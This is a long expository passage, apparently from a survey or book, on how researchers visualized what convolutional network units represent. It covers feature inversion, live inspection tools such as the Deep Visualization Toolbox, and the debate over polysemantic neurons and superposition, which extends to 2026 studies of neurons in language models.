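‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ |x(i, j)|⁶ + λ₂ Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

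apart from a constant that scales the pixel values. The sums run over all pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The first term is the loss, which pulls the reconstruction's activations towards those of the photograph. It is 0 for a perfect match, and dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² makes it 1 for an image that produces no activity, so its scale doesn't depend on how large a layer's activations are.

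The second term keeps pixel values in a normal range. Because of the sixth power, doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64.

The third term is the total-variation prior, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Its usual form has β = 1, but this left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Suppose the brightness rises by 10 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, a single jump of 10 gets the same penalty as ten steps of 1, so the prior doesn't discourage the jump. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 10 for the ten steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2, which removed the spikes but also softened real edges.

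Apart from these general priors, the search uses only the code, whereas the deconvnet also uses the switches from the layers below. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) ran a deconvnet from whole layers and concluded that VGG removes irrelevant background better than AlexNet. Its pictures are weaker evidence of what a layer keeps than those from the search, since some of the detail may come from the switches.

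### From near-copies to rearranged parts

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs, using a stronger total-variation prior for the higher layers. They measured the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

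| Layer | Error in the code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | Almost a copy |
| Third convolutional | 14.4% | Faithful, slightly fuzzy |
| Fifth convolutional | 25.7% | Faithful, fuzzier |
| First fully connected | 18.6% | Similar parts, differently arranged |
| Second fully connected | 17.1% | Similar parts, some of them repeated |
| Class scores | 8.5% | A sketch with some recognizable parts |

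For comparison, the same method had an error of 28.1% on HOG, and HOGgles had 66.2%.

Reconstructions from the class scores have the lowest error but are the least faithful to the original image. A search can match 1,000 scores more easily than the 290,400 activations of the first layer, and many different images produce similar scores. With a much weaker prior, the match to the class scores was even closer, but the result barely resembled a natural image. Reconstructions from the upper layers therefore depend heavily on the prior, whose strength Mahendran and Vedaldi chose partly by eye.

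They also inverted the two halves of the early layers separately. The reconstructions from one half showed mostly colour, and those from the other showed mostly sharp edges. This matches the difference Krizhevsky and colleagues had seen between the two graphics cards' filters when they displayed them as images.

### Several images for one code

Each random start leads to a different reconstruction. If the reconstructions match the code about equally well, their differences show what the layer ignores. Otherwise, the differences could be failures of the search. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) checked this with 24 starts for each of 24 photographs. Except with the strongest prior, the errors for one photograph had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. With a suitable prior, AlexNet also gave more than 80% of the reconstructions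 the same label as the original in most cases.

Reconstructions of a spoonbill from VGG's last block of convolutional layers differed slightly in the position of its legs. Those from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different sizes. Reconstructions of an abstract painting kept its texture, but the shapes and colours were in different places each time. The top layers seem to represent a photograph and a scrambled arrangement of its parts in nearly the same way.

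The restarts reveal only some of a layer's invariances, because the prior rules out most of the images that share a code.

### Predicting the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to turn codes back into images. They trained a separate decoder f for each layer of AlexNet, using ImageNet photographs, to minimize the average of

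‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

Once trained, a decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

The results are blurred because many photographs could have produced a given code, but the decoder has to output a single image. The image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these photographs, weighted by their probability. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing either colour gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25. Similarly, if the code doesn't determine the exact position of an edge, the decoder draws a smooth transition. The blur therefore shows which details the code doesn't determine.

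But the average image usually doesn't have the code that it came from. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, measured errors in both the pixels and the code. An error of 100% is what a randomly chosen photograph would give. These are the results for AlexNet's first fully connected layer:

| Method | Error in the pixels | Error in the code |
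|---|---|---|
| Search by Mahendran and Vedaldi | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained on three losses | 55% | 48% |

The blurred picture's activations in AlexNet differ from the original's almost as much as an unrelated photograph's do. The last decoder in the table was also trained to match the activations of a convolutional layer and to produce images that another network, which was being trained to distinguish them from real photographs, would classify as real. Its pictures were much sharper.

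### Colour and position in the class scores

Even from the class scores, the decoder of 2015 recovered a photograph's colours and the rough positions of large objects, both of which the search had lost. The search can return any smooth image with nearly the right code, including one with the wrong colours if colour changes the code only slightly. The decoder had learned from a large collection of photographs which colours usually go with such slight changes. A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the code.

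Dosovitskiy and Brox tested which class scores carry colour information by making green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple. They reconstructed each version from all 1,000 scores, from the five largest with the rest set to zero, and from all except the five largest. The reconstructions from all the scores had the right colours. Removing the five largest scores made little difference, while keeping only those five lost much of the image. Most of the recoverable information is therefore in the scores of classes to which the network assigns low probabilities. A green object might slightly raise the scores of many classes that are often green.

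The comparison is somewhat biased against the top five scores, because setting the other 995 to zero gives the decoder an input unlike anything in its training, while setting only five to zero changes the input much less. Removing or keeping five random scores would have been a useful control. But the test does show that the decoder can still reconstruct the image without the top five scores.

The exact strength of each activation in the first fully connected layer has little effect on the reconstruction. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set all the nonzero activations to the same value, the reconstruction barely changed. Setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded it more. Almost all the recoverable information is therefore in which neurons are active, which is also the kind of information guided backpropagation keeps from the forward pass. *Readout Representation* (2025) similarly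 found that reconstructions from early and middle layers of VGG-19 stayed faithful even after large changes to the activations.

### Detail that the decoder adds

A decoder learns what photographs usually look like, so it can add details that the code doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG features from greyscale images. The decoder usually coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, though it sometimes got the colour of other things wrong.

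The apples are good evidence that the colours in the AlexNet reconstructions were not also guesses. The three photographs differed only in hue, and a decoder that relied on what apples usually look like would not have produced a blue apple.

Details that a decoder adds are harder to notice in a sharp reconstruction than in a blurred one, where the blur at least shows which parts are uncertain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder in 2016 without the loss on activations, its images were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph.

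Later methods deal with this by producing several images for each code. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution over images. *FeatInv* (Neukirch and Vielhaben, 2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model guided by the feature maps at each position. As with the restarts of 2014, the code doesn't fix the details that change between samples.

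In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) first predict an average image and the uncertainty of each part. A generative model then turns random samples from this prediction into sharp images. They tested the method on five modern networks. CLIP gave the recovered image the same label as the original about 80% of the time. Starting from the average alone made the pixels more accurate but the images less realistic, the same trade-off as in 2016.

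### Information that the classifier doesn't use

Inversion shows what information is present in a layer, but not whether the classifier uses it. Suppose one neuron in a layer records the brightness of the image and another records fur, and the next layer gives the brightness neuron a weight of zero. An inversion would recover the brightness perfectly, although it has no effect on any class score.

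A good reconstruction does not show that a layer has learned anything useful. The clearest evidence comes from untrained networks. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) ran a search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's on VGG-19 with random weights. The reconstructions were better than those from the trained network, especially in the higher layers. For their main results, they chose each layer's weights from several random sets by how well each set reconstructed one image, but random weights also beat the trained ones without this selection. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same result when a trained decoder reconstructs the image, and suggests that a trained network discards information irrelevant to classification.

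Training can also make a network keep more of the image. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues compared two image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained on tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes, although its training data also differed somewhat. The researchers also found a single linear transformation that swapped red and blue in the reconstruction when applied to the features at every position. These features therefore represent colour in a simple form, but this doesn't show whether later tasks depend on it.

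To test whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output, as they do with occlusion. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this by recolouring images of apples, and concluded that colour can matter a great deal for classification.

Perera and colleagues heavily compressed the features of ConvNeXt, a modern convnet, and retrained their inversion method on the compressed features. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points from 86.4%, but a score for how well another program could outline objects in the recovered images fell from 65.9% to 37.7%. Much of the detail that inversion had recovered was evidently not needed to label the photographs.

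The distinction matters less for privacy. Some cameras and phones run the first layers of a network on the device and send only the features to a server. Anyone who can invert those features can see much of the photograph, including details the network would never have used, so sending only features protects the image less than people often assume.

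## Software for inspecting units live

At the 2014 NIPS machine learning conference, Yosinski and Lipson presented *Playing with Convnets*, which connected a video camera to a trained convnet and displayed the activations as people moved in front of the camera. Visitors could see how units responded to their own images instead of the ones a researcher had chosen for a printed figure. In 2015, Yosinski, Lipson and three colleagues released a fuller version, the Deep Visualization Toolbox, with the paper that introduced their image priors.

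The toolbox runs a close copy of AlexNet on a webcam feed or on image files. Yosinski and colleagues wrote it for newcomers who use ready-made networks without knowing why they work, and for experts looking for ways to improve a model. They thought several kinds of picture shown side by side would explain a unit better than any one alone.

### A session with the toolbox

The user first compiles a modified version of Caffe, a deep learning framework, then downloads the network and 1.1 gigabytes of prepared pictures. The program needs these pictures because some of its methods are too slow to run live, so only part of its window responds to the camera. According to the installation guide, *DeepVis Toolbox* (Yosinski, 2015), searching the 1.3 million training images for the nine that most activate each unit took 40 hours.

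| Part of the window | What it shows | Changes with the camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The current frame | Yes |
| Layer | Every feature map of the chosen layer | Yes |
| Selected unit | One feature map, enlarged | Yes |
| Backward pass | The selected unit's gradient or deconvnet projection | Yes |
| Top images | The nine training patches that activate the unit most | No |
| Projections of the top images | Their deconvnet pictures | No |
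| Synthesized images | Nine results of activation maximization | No |

In a session based on the paper's examples, a user might sit in front of the camera and select the fifth convolutional layer. Its 256 feature maps, each with 13 by 13 values, appear as small grey squares in a 16 by 16 grid. Map 151 has a bright spot where the user's face is, so the user selects it and sees that the spot moves when they move. The top nine images are all human faces, which suggests that the unit detects human faces. The user then loads a photograph of lions, and the map lights up at their faces too. It also responds to a cat, so the user can quickly see that the first guess was too narrow.

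The backward pass can suggest which changes to the input to try next. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, Aaron Bornstein describes a recorded session in which Yosinski says that a face unit would respond more strongly to "darker eyes, and rosier lips". Only the plain gradient can support such a claim, because the deconvnet, which the toolbox also offers, does not compute true derivatives.

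The backward pane is sometimes plain grey because Caffe normally skips the derivatives for the pixels, which training doesn't need, and the toolbox then receives only zeros. A user who didn't know this could easily conclude that nothing in the image affects the unit. Adding one line to the file that describes the network fixes the problem.

### Faces, text and a flickering output

Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find individual units in the fourth and fifth layers that seemed to detect faces, text, flowers and fruit. They had expected the network to spread such information over many units. ImageNet has no class for faces or text, so the network learned to detect them without labels. The researchers attributed this to faces and text being useful partial evidence for other classes. By moving around in front of the camera, they also found units whose activations followed shoulders.

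In their occlusion experiments, Zeiler and Fergus had already found units that respond to text and faces, but the toolbox made it easy to vary the face. Yosinski and colleagues report that unit 151 keeps responding when the face's size, pose, lighting or surroundings change, though they give no measurements.

Another unit in the fifth layer has nine top images that all show dog faces, but during one session it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The synthesized images partly show this second response. The top images and their deconvnet projections contain no flowers, so anyone who used only the method of Zeiler and Fergus would have concluded that the unit detects only dogs.

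The network usually gave photographs from the web a confident, correct label. A webcam view of a person at a desk often contains nothing from the 1,000 classes, so Yosinski and colleagues expected low, steady class probabilities. The probabilities were low, but they changed constantly, often because of camera noise alone.

Softmax probably accounts for some of the flicker in the class probabilities. With two classes, raising one class's score by 1 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the scores were equal, but only from 0.99995 to 0.99998 if that class was already 10 ahead. The same noise is therefore much more visible when no class is clearly ahead. But the two fully connected layers below the class scores also flickered, and softmax doesn't affect those.

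Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the last three layers are sensitive to small changes in the input, while much of the computation below them is more robust. The display exaggerates this difference, though it may be real. A feature map can change at many of its 169 positions and still show a bright spot in the same place. A fully connected neuron has only one value, so every change is visible. A fairer comparison would measure how much each layer changes between frames, relative to its usual activity.

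### Guessing and checking

The main advantage of live input is speed. If a unit seems to respond to faces, the user can cover the eyes, turn around or hold up a drawing and see the result immediately, which isn't possible with a printed figure. Live input also allows intervention, as occlusion does. The user changes the scene and watches the activation, so the test doesn't depend on whether a backward pass accurately shows what the unit responds to.

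It is still a weak test unless the user is careful. Suppose a user tries five scenes, some with a face and some without, and looks for a unit that is on exactly when a face is present. A unit that turns on and off at random, regardless of faces, will match all five scenes with probability 1/32. In a layer of 256 such units, about eight will match by chance. Five more scenes would reduce the expected number to 0.25, but only if the user picks the unit first and then tests it on the new scenes.

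Real units do not respond at random, but it is hard to tell from a webcam what they are responding to. A face usually appears with skin, hair and shoulders, at a certain distance from the camera, and a unit could be responding to any of these. The scenes tested also depend on what is in the room. Unless the user keeps a record of them, it is easy to remember one striking response and forget several failures.

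Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds models that people can read directly, raised a related objection when she spoke to Nautilus. She said there can be many explanations of what a complex model is doing, and asked whether people just pick the one they want to be correct. Bornstein replies that synthesized images partly meet the objection, because the program finds them without a person choosing the scene. They help less than he suggests, because Yosinski's team chose the priors by looking at the results, and without any priors the search often produces an image that looks like static.

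Going through every unit in a layer at least avoids picking only the striking ones. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) does this by eye, using synthesized images for a layer of 512 units, and counts around 50 units related to dogs but only one that clearly detects cats. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds and only five are domestic cats, which makes the number of dog units less surprising than the author found it. The count still depends on one person's reading of the images, and some units were hard to interpret.

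People can quickly come to treat observations like these as facts. KTH's *Lecture 8* (2017), from a deep learning course in Stockholm, reprints the picture of unit 151 and lists its response to human and animal faces among the things we "know". The claim is probably right, but the evidence for it was a few photographs and some informal testing with a webcam.

### Other tools of 2014 to 2016

Several other programs let people look inside a network, and they differ mostly in their intended users. ConvNetJS, a library by Andrej Karpathy, trains small convnets inside a web browser, so a student needs no special hardware or installation. The page shows each layer's activations during training and can also display the filters. KTH's slides reproduce the filters of the first three layers from the ConvNetJS CIFAR-10 demonstration, with the comment that those beyond the first layer are "just not that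 interesting".

Google released TensorFlow Playground in 2016 for people new to neural networks. The user builds a small fully connected network, rather than a convnet, and trains it to separate orange points from blue ones on a plane. Each neuron appears as a coloured square that shows its output at every point of the plane.

That square describes the neuron completely, because the input has only two coordinates. No comparable picture exists for a unit in AlexNet, whose input has 150,528 numbers. Top images, projections and synthesized images each show a tiny selection of the possible inputs, and most of their problems come from how that selection is made. The Playground is a good introduction to training, but it can lead beginners to think a large network is easier to inspect than it is.

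Some tools were meant to help engineers diagnose networks that were not training properly. Bruckner (2014) presented one in *ML-o-scope*, a technical report from Berkeley. Bruckner's related program, *DeepViz*, runs in a browser and loads snapshots saved during training, along with statistics on the network's predictions at each snapshot. The user can therefore compare the network at different stages, while the Deep Visualization Toolbox shows only the finished network.

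CNNVis, from 2016, was also for experts, but it addressed the difficulty of displaying large networks. A screen can hold 256 feature maps, but not every connection between two layers of that size. CNNVis groups similar neurons into clusters and draws the connections between the clusters, so an expert can follow a signal through the whole network. The Deep Visualization Toolbox can compute how one chosen unit affects another, but it displays one layer at a time and has no overview of the connections. However, the picture in CNNVis depends on the rule for deciding which neurons are similar, and clustering can hide an unusual neuron in a group.

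FeatureVis, the library of Grün and colleagues, is a set of functions rather than a window. It serves researchers who build convnets in MATLAB with the MatConvNet package, and it works on any network made from that package's standard layers, including networks that estimate a person's pose or the depth of a scene. The functions follow a taxonomy with three classes:

- **Input modification** treats the network as a black box, changes the image and measures the effect. Occlusion is the main example.
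- **Deconvolutional methods** work backwards through the layers from an activation to the pixels. Grün and colleagues include plain gradients, guided backpropagation and class activation maps here.
- **Input reconstruction** searches for an image that activates a unit or matches a layer's activations.

Having the methods in one library makes them easy to compare on the same photograph. While testing it, Grün and colleagues noticed that the colour of the occluding square affected which regions appeared important, so they let the user choose a colour or fill the square with random values. Later work on missing pixels measured this problem. They planned to add live interaction in a future version of the library.

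*mNeuron*, a MATLAB program by Wei, Zhou and colleagues, does only the third kind of task. It adapts Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion code to synthesize images for single neurons, and supports networks from Caffe and MatConvNet.

### From the toolbox to current feature browsers

The code of the Deep Visualization Toolbox is still public, but it was last updated in January 2020. It needs its own branch of Caffe, a framework most researchers have long abandoned for newer ones, so few people are likely to run it today. Kogan (2017), in *What Neural Networks See*, kept the toolbox's camera input in a simpler application that lets anyone look through the layers of a network.

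Other successors kept the prepared pictures but had no camera input. An appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah's team, lets readers click through every unit in GoogLeNet's layers 3a to 5b without installing anything. Publishing every unit is an improvement because readers can check whether the article's examples are typical. But they can't try a new image, so they could not have discovered the flowers on the blanket.

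In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe the research as a continuation of DeepDream, Google's psychedelic pictures of 2015, with the new aim of showing what individual neurons do. Google also released Lucid, the code for making the images. In 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a similar collection for eight vision networks.

Commercial software now includes the methods as standard functions. MathWorks' *Visualization and Interpretability*, part of MATLAB's documentation in 2026, lists occlusion sensitivity, Grad-CAM and deep dream beside plots of training progress. An engineer can now do in a few lines of code what once required a special build of Caffe. However, these functions explain or synthesize a single image and don't show a whole layer live.

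The closest relative of the toolbox today is probably Neuronpedia, a public website for language models, whose creators released its code in 2025. Most of its pages describe features, which are learned combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. Each page shows the passages of text that activate a feature most. A visitor can also type a new sentence and see which words activate the feature, a quick test like the one the webcam provided in the toolbox. The page also reports how often the feature is active over a large sample of text, which the toolbox never did for its units. With such a figure, a user could see that a supposed face detector was mislabeled because it was active on half of all photographs.

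## Units that respond to several different things

Researchers used the grids of top images, the synthesized pictures and the webcam sessions to examine one unit at a time and find the thing it responds to. This assumes that each unit responds to only one thing. A layer could instead store information in combinations of units, so that no unit means much alone. Szegedy and colleagues raised this doubt in 2013, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples.

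### Images chosen by a random direction

Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x. The top images for unit i are those that maximize

φ(x) · v

where v has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced v with random numbers, so the search returned the images that most excited a random mixture of all the units. They did this for a convnet trained on MNIST, using the test digits, and for AlexNet, using ImageNet's validation photographs.

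The images that most strongly activated a random direction, meaning a random mixture of a layer's units, seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. For example, one MNIST unit appeared to respond to diagonal straight strokes, and one random direction to loops at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the whole space of activations, rather than the individual units, contains the meaningful information.

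The evidence was a few rows of images that Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye. They reported no comparison with an untrained network or with raw pixels, where the top images for a random direction might also look alike. Some of their descriptions were loose, such as that of a unit that responded to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one.

A unit's top images don't show how strongly it responds to other things. Suppose one unit in a layer has an activation near 5 for photographs of dogs and near 1 for photographs of cars, and a second unit has the reverse. The mixture 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 is then about 4.6 for cars and 3.8 for dogs. The top images are all cars for both the second unit and the mixture, although the second unit separates cars from dogs far better. The difference appears only among the images that a top-nine grid leaves out.

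The experiment shows that a coherent set of top images, like those in the grids of Zeiler and Fergus, is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. It doesn't show that units and random mixtures are equally meaningful.

### A test that looks beyond the top images

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used a numerical score to compare units with random directions. They assembled photographs in which people had outlined or labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values over the whole collection. They then divided the area these places shared with a concept by the total area the two covered, and counted the unit as a detector of that concept if the result exceeded 0.04.

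They applied the score to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a copy trained to recognize scenes, and then to 256 mixtures of those units produced by a random rotation of the activation space, which loses no information. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Rotation also reduced the number of concepts matched in a copy trained on ImageNet.

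The rotated layer was about as useful for classification as the original. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original.

They also found a random mixture whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, but it scored lower than the best single unit over the whole collection, as we would expect from the example with dogs and cars.

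The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and a unit that responds to something outside the list of concepts gets no credit. But both limits apply equally to units and mixtures, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference. A likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training can affect the units' own directions differently from other directions. Szegedy and colleagues had compared their result with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Word vectors keep their structure under any rotation, so the comparison is less apt for a layer with ReLUs.

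The two experiments conflict only partly, because Szegedy and colleagues focused on the last layer of features, which is fully connected in AlexNet, while Zhou and colleagues tested a convolutional layer. Units in the fully connected layers may well be harder to interpret, as a 2016 study of AlexNet suggests.

### Ten starting points for one unit

Activation maximization normally produces one image per unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that this hides part of what a unit responds to. A unit that detects bell peppers, for example, must respond to red, green and yellow ones. If nothing steers the gradient ascent toward one colour, different parts of the image may develop into different peppers, which would explain some of the odd colours in earlier visualizations.

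Their remedy was to start each ascent from an average of similar photographs. For a class unit in a close copy of AlexNet, the procedure is:

1. Take all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
2. Record each photograph's code in the second fully connected layer, a list of 4,096 activations.
3. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
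4. Place the codes on a plane with t-SNE, a program that puts similar codes close together.
5. Divide the points into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
6. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Run activation maximization from each average, with the total-variation prior and small random shifts of the image.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs, and 15 worked best.

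For the bell pepper class, one cluster produced a single red pepper on a white background and another produced several red peppers. A third produced yellow peppers, and three more produced green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background, respectively. The cluster of stuffed peppers did not produce a stuffed pepper. In a separate test, gradient ascent that started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper seemed to turn it into a whole one. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that gradient ascent tends to produce them.

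The differences between the ten images come partly from the starting averages, which already contain the colours and rough layout of each cluster, but the ascent can override them. For the ostrich unit, it produced ostriches even when it started from an average of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs of different kinds, the result usually resembled one kind or the other rather than a mixture. An image that stays close to its starting average is therefore some evidence that the unit responds to that view, but it doesn't show that the unit distinguishes that view from the others.

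K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so the number of views is a choice rather than a finding. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten and left how to find the true number as an open question.

### Different views or unrelated things?

The ten images the method returns may show different views of one category, such as red and green peppers or the inside and outside of a cinema, as one would expect from a unit trained to recognize that category. They may also show unrelated things. Researchers now call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic, a word that Nguyen and colleagues did not use.

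Nearly all the evidence in "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" is of units that respond to different views of the same thing. The evidence that units respond to unrelated things comes from the two hidden fully connected layers, where the paper examines two units from each in detail. For each hidden unit, the researchers collected the 1,000 validation photographs that activated it most. One unit's synthesized image looked like a turtle mixed with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most showed turtles, divers, whales and sharks, but the full 1,000 also included bells, human faces and trucks, which suggests that the unit doesn't respond only to things under water.

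The larger set makes units look more mixed than they are. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so any 1,000 photographs from it come from at least 20 classes. A perfect ostrich detector's set would contain 50 photographs of ostriches and 950 of other things. The ostrich unit's set did contain clusters of leopards and lizards. Nguyen and colleagues tried sets of 25 to 150 photographs and saw no improvement in the synthesized images, but they did not publish those results.

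Gradient ascent on the underwater unit produced nearly the same image, a turtle with goggles, even when it started from averages of faces or cars. If the unit responded to several separate things, one might expect several different images. The single image could mean that all the photographs share one feature, or that the unit adds up several features and responds most to a picture containing them all.

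To find out, Nguyen and colleagues traced the unit's activations back to the pixels with the deconvnet and with layer-wise relevance propagation. The deconvnet pictures were too noisy to interpret. The relevance maps highlighted the outlines of different objects, and the researchers suggested that the unit might respond to any circular outline that vaguely resembles goggles, but they left the question open. In hindsight, neither method was well suited to answering it, because deconvnet pictures and most relevance maps barely change when a different unit is chosen.

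The paper is therefore weak evidence for polysemantic units, although later researchers cite it as an early observation of them. The unit in the Deep Visualization Toolbox that responded to dog faces and to flowers on a blanket is similar. Such a unit may respond to two separate features, but it is hard to rule out that it responds to a single shape or texture that the images share.

### More features than units

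The best-known polysemantic unit, in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. By 2022, the leading explanation for such units was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in small artificial networks. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this is the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Some units must then help represent more than one feature.

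For example, two units can represent three things if cats activate only unit 1, apples activate only unit 2, and cars activate both. With u₁ and u₂ as the activations, each either 0 or 1, the next layer can compute

cat = ReLU(u₁ − u₂), apple = ReLU(u₂ − u₁), car = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

Unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, yet each object is identified correctly when it appears alone. The scheme fails when a cat and an apple appear together, because the next layer then detects a car. The scheme is therefore only worthwhile for things that seldom occur together. In a layer with hundreds of units, the confusion can be milder, because the space of possible activations has far more nearly perpendicular directions than the layer has units.

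A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated layer of Zhou and colleagues had as many dimensions as the original and held the same information, but each of its units mixed the activations of many original units.

If superposition is common, pictures of single units are the wrong starting point for understanding a network. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned from units to the features found by sparse autoencoders, extra networks that learn to split a layer's activations into more features than the layer has units.

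### The case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view.

Cammarata and colleagues found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original GoogLeNet. After changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata therefore attributes the earlier confusion to faults in the architecture and weak visualization tools.

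Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *推翻一切！* ("Overturn Everything!", 2026) that Cammarata now thinks the cat and car unit detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes and jets of water from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it. The earlier synthesized images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that gradient ascent added whiskers and fur. This is the same kind of explanation as the goggles of 2016, but it is more convincing here because it also covers images that contain neither cats nor cars. However, a description as broad as "V shape" could fit many photographs by chance.

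Leiphone also reports that Cammarata tested superposition directly by reducing an early layer of GoogLeNet from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network. The ten units remained readable but covered broader categories, such as curves at any angle instead of curves at one angle. This result counts against superposition in that layer. However, superposition works best for things that rarely appear together, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so a later layer would have been a harder test.

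### Two measures from language models

The most widely quoted number in the essay comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model rather than a convnet. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

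An earlier study had found good short explanations for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-2 is an older model and the earlier study counted an explanation as good only if it accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. That is a much stricter test than whether a neuron has one main function.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that moderate responses, which methods based on top examples ignore, have little effect, at least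 in this model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what a neuron contributes to the model's output, not only what makes it fire. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains, a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

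One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The pictures from 2013 to 2016 mostly show what activates a unit, and by that standard this neuron would look polysemantic. The 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input.

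Other work supports parts of the reversal. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running total that the layers share, but not in the neurons. That would make both views partly right.

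The most direct reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai (2026). It measures how many neurons each of 23 language models needs to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a single function, explaining one prediction would involve far more neurons in the largest model than in the smallest. The reply does not test the 90% estimate itself, which inneratom-ai plans to do in a separate study.

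## What the images showed about a hierarchy of features

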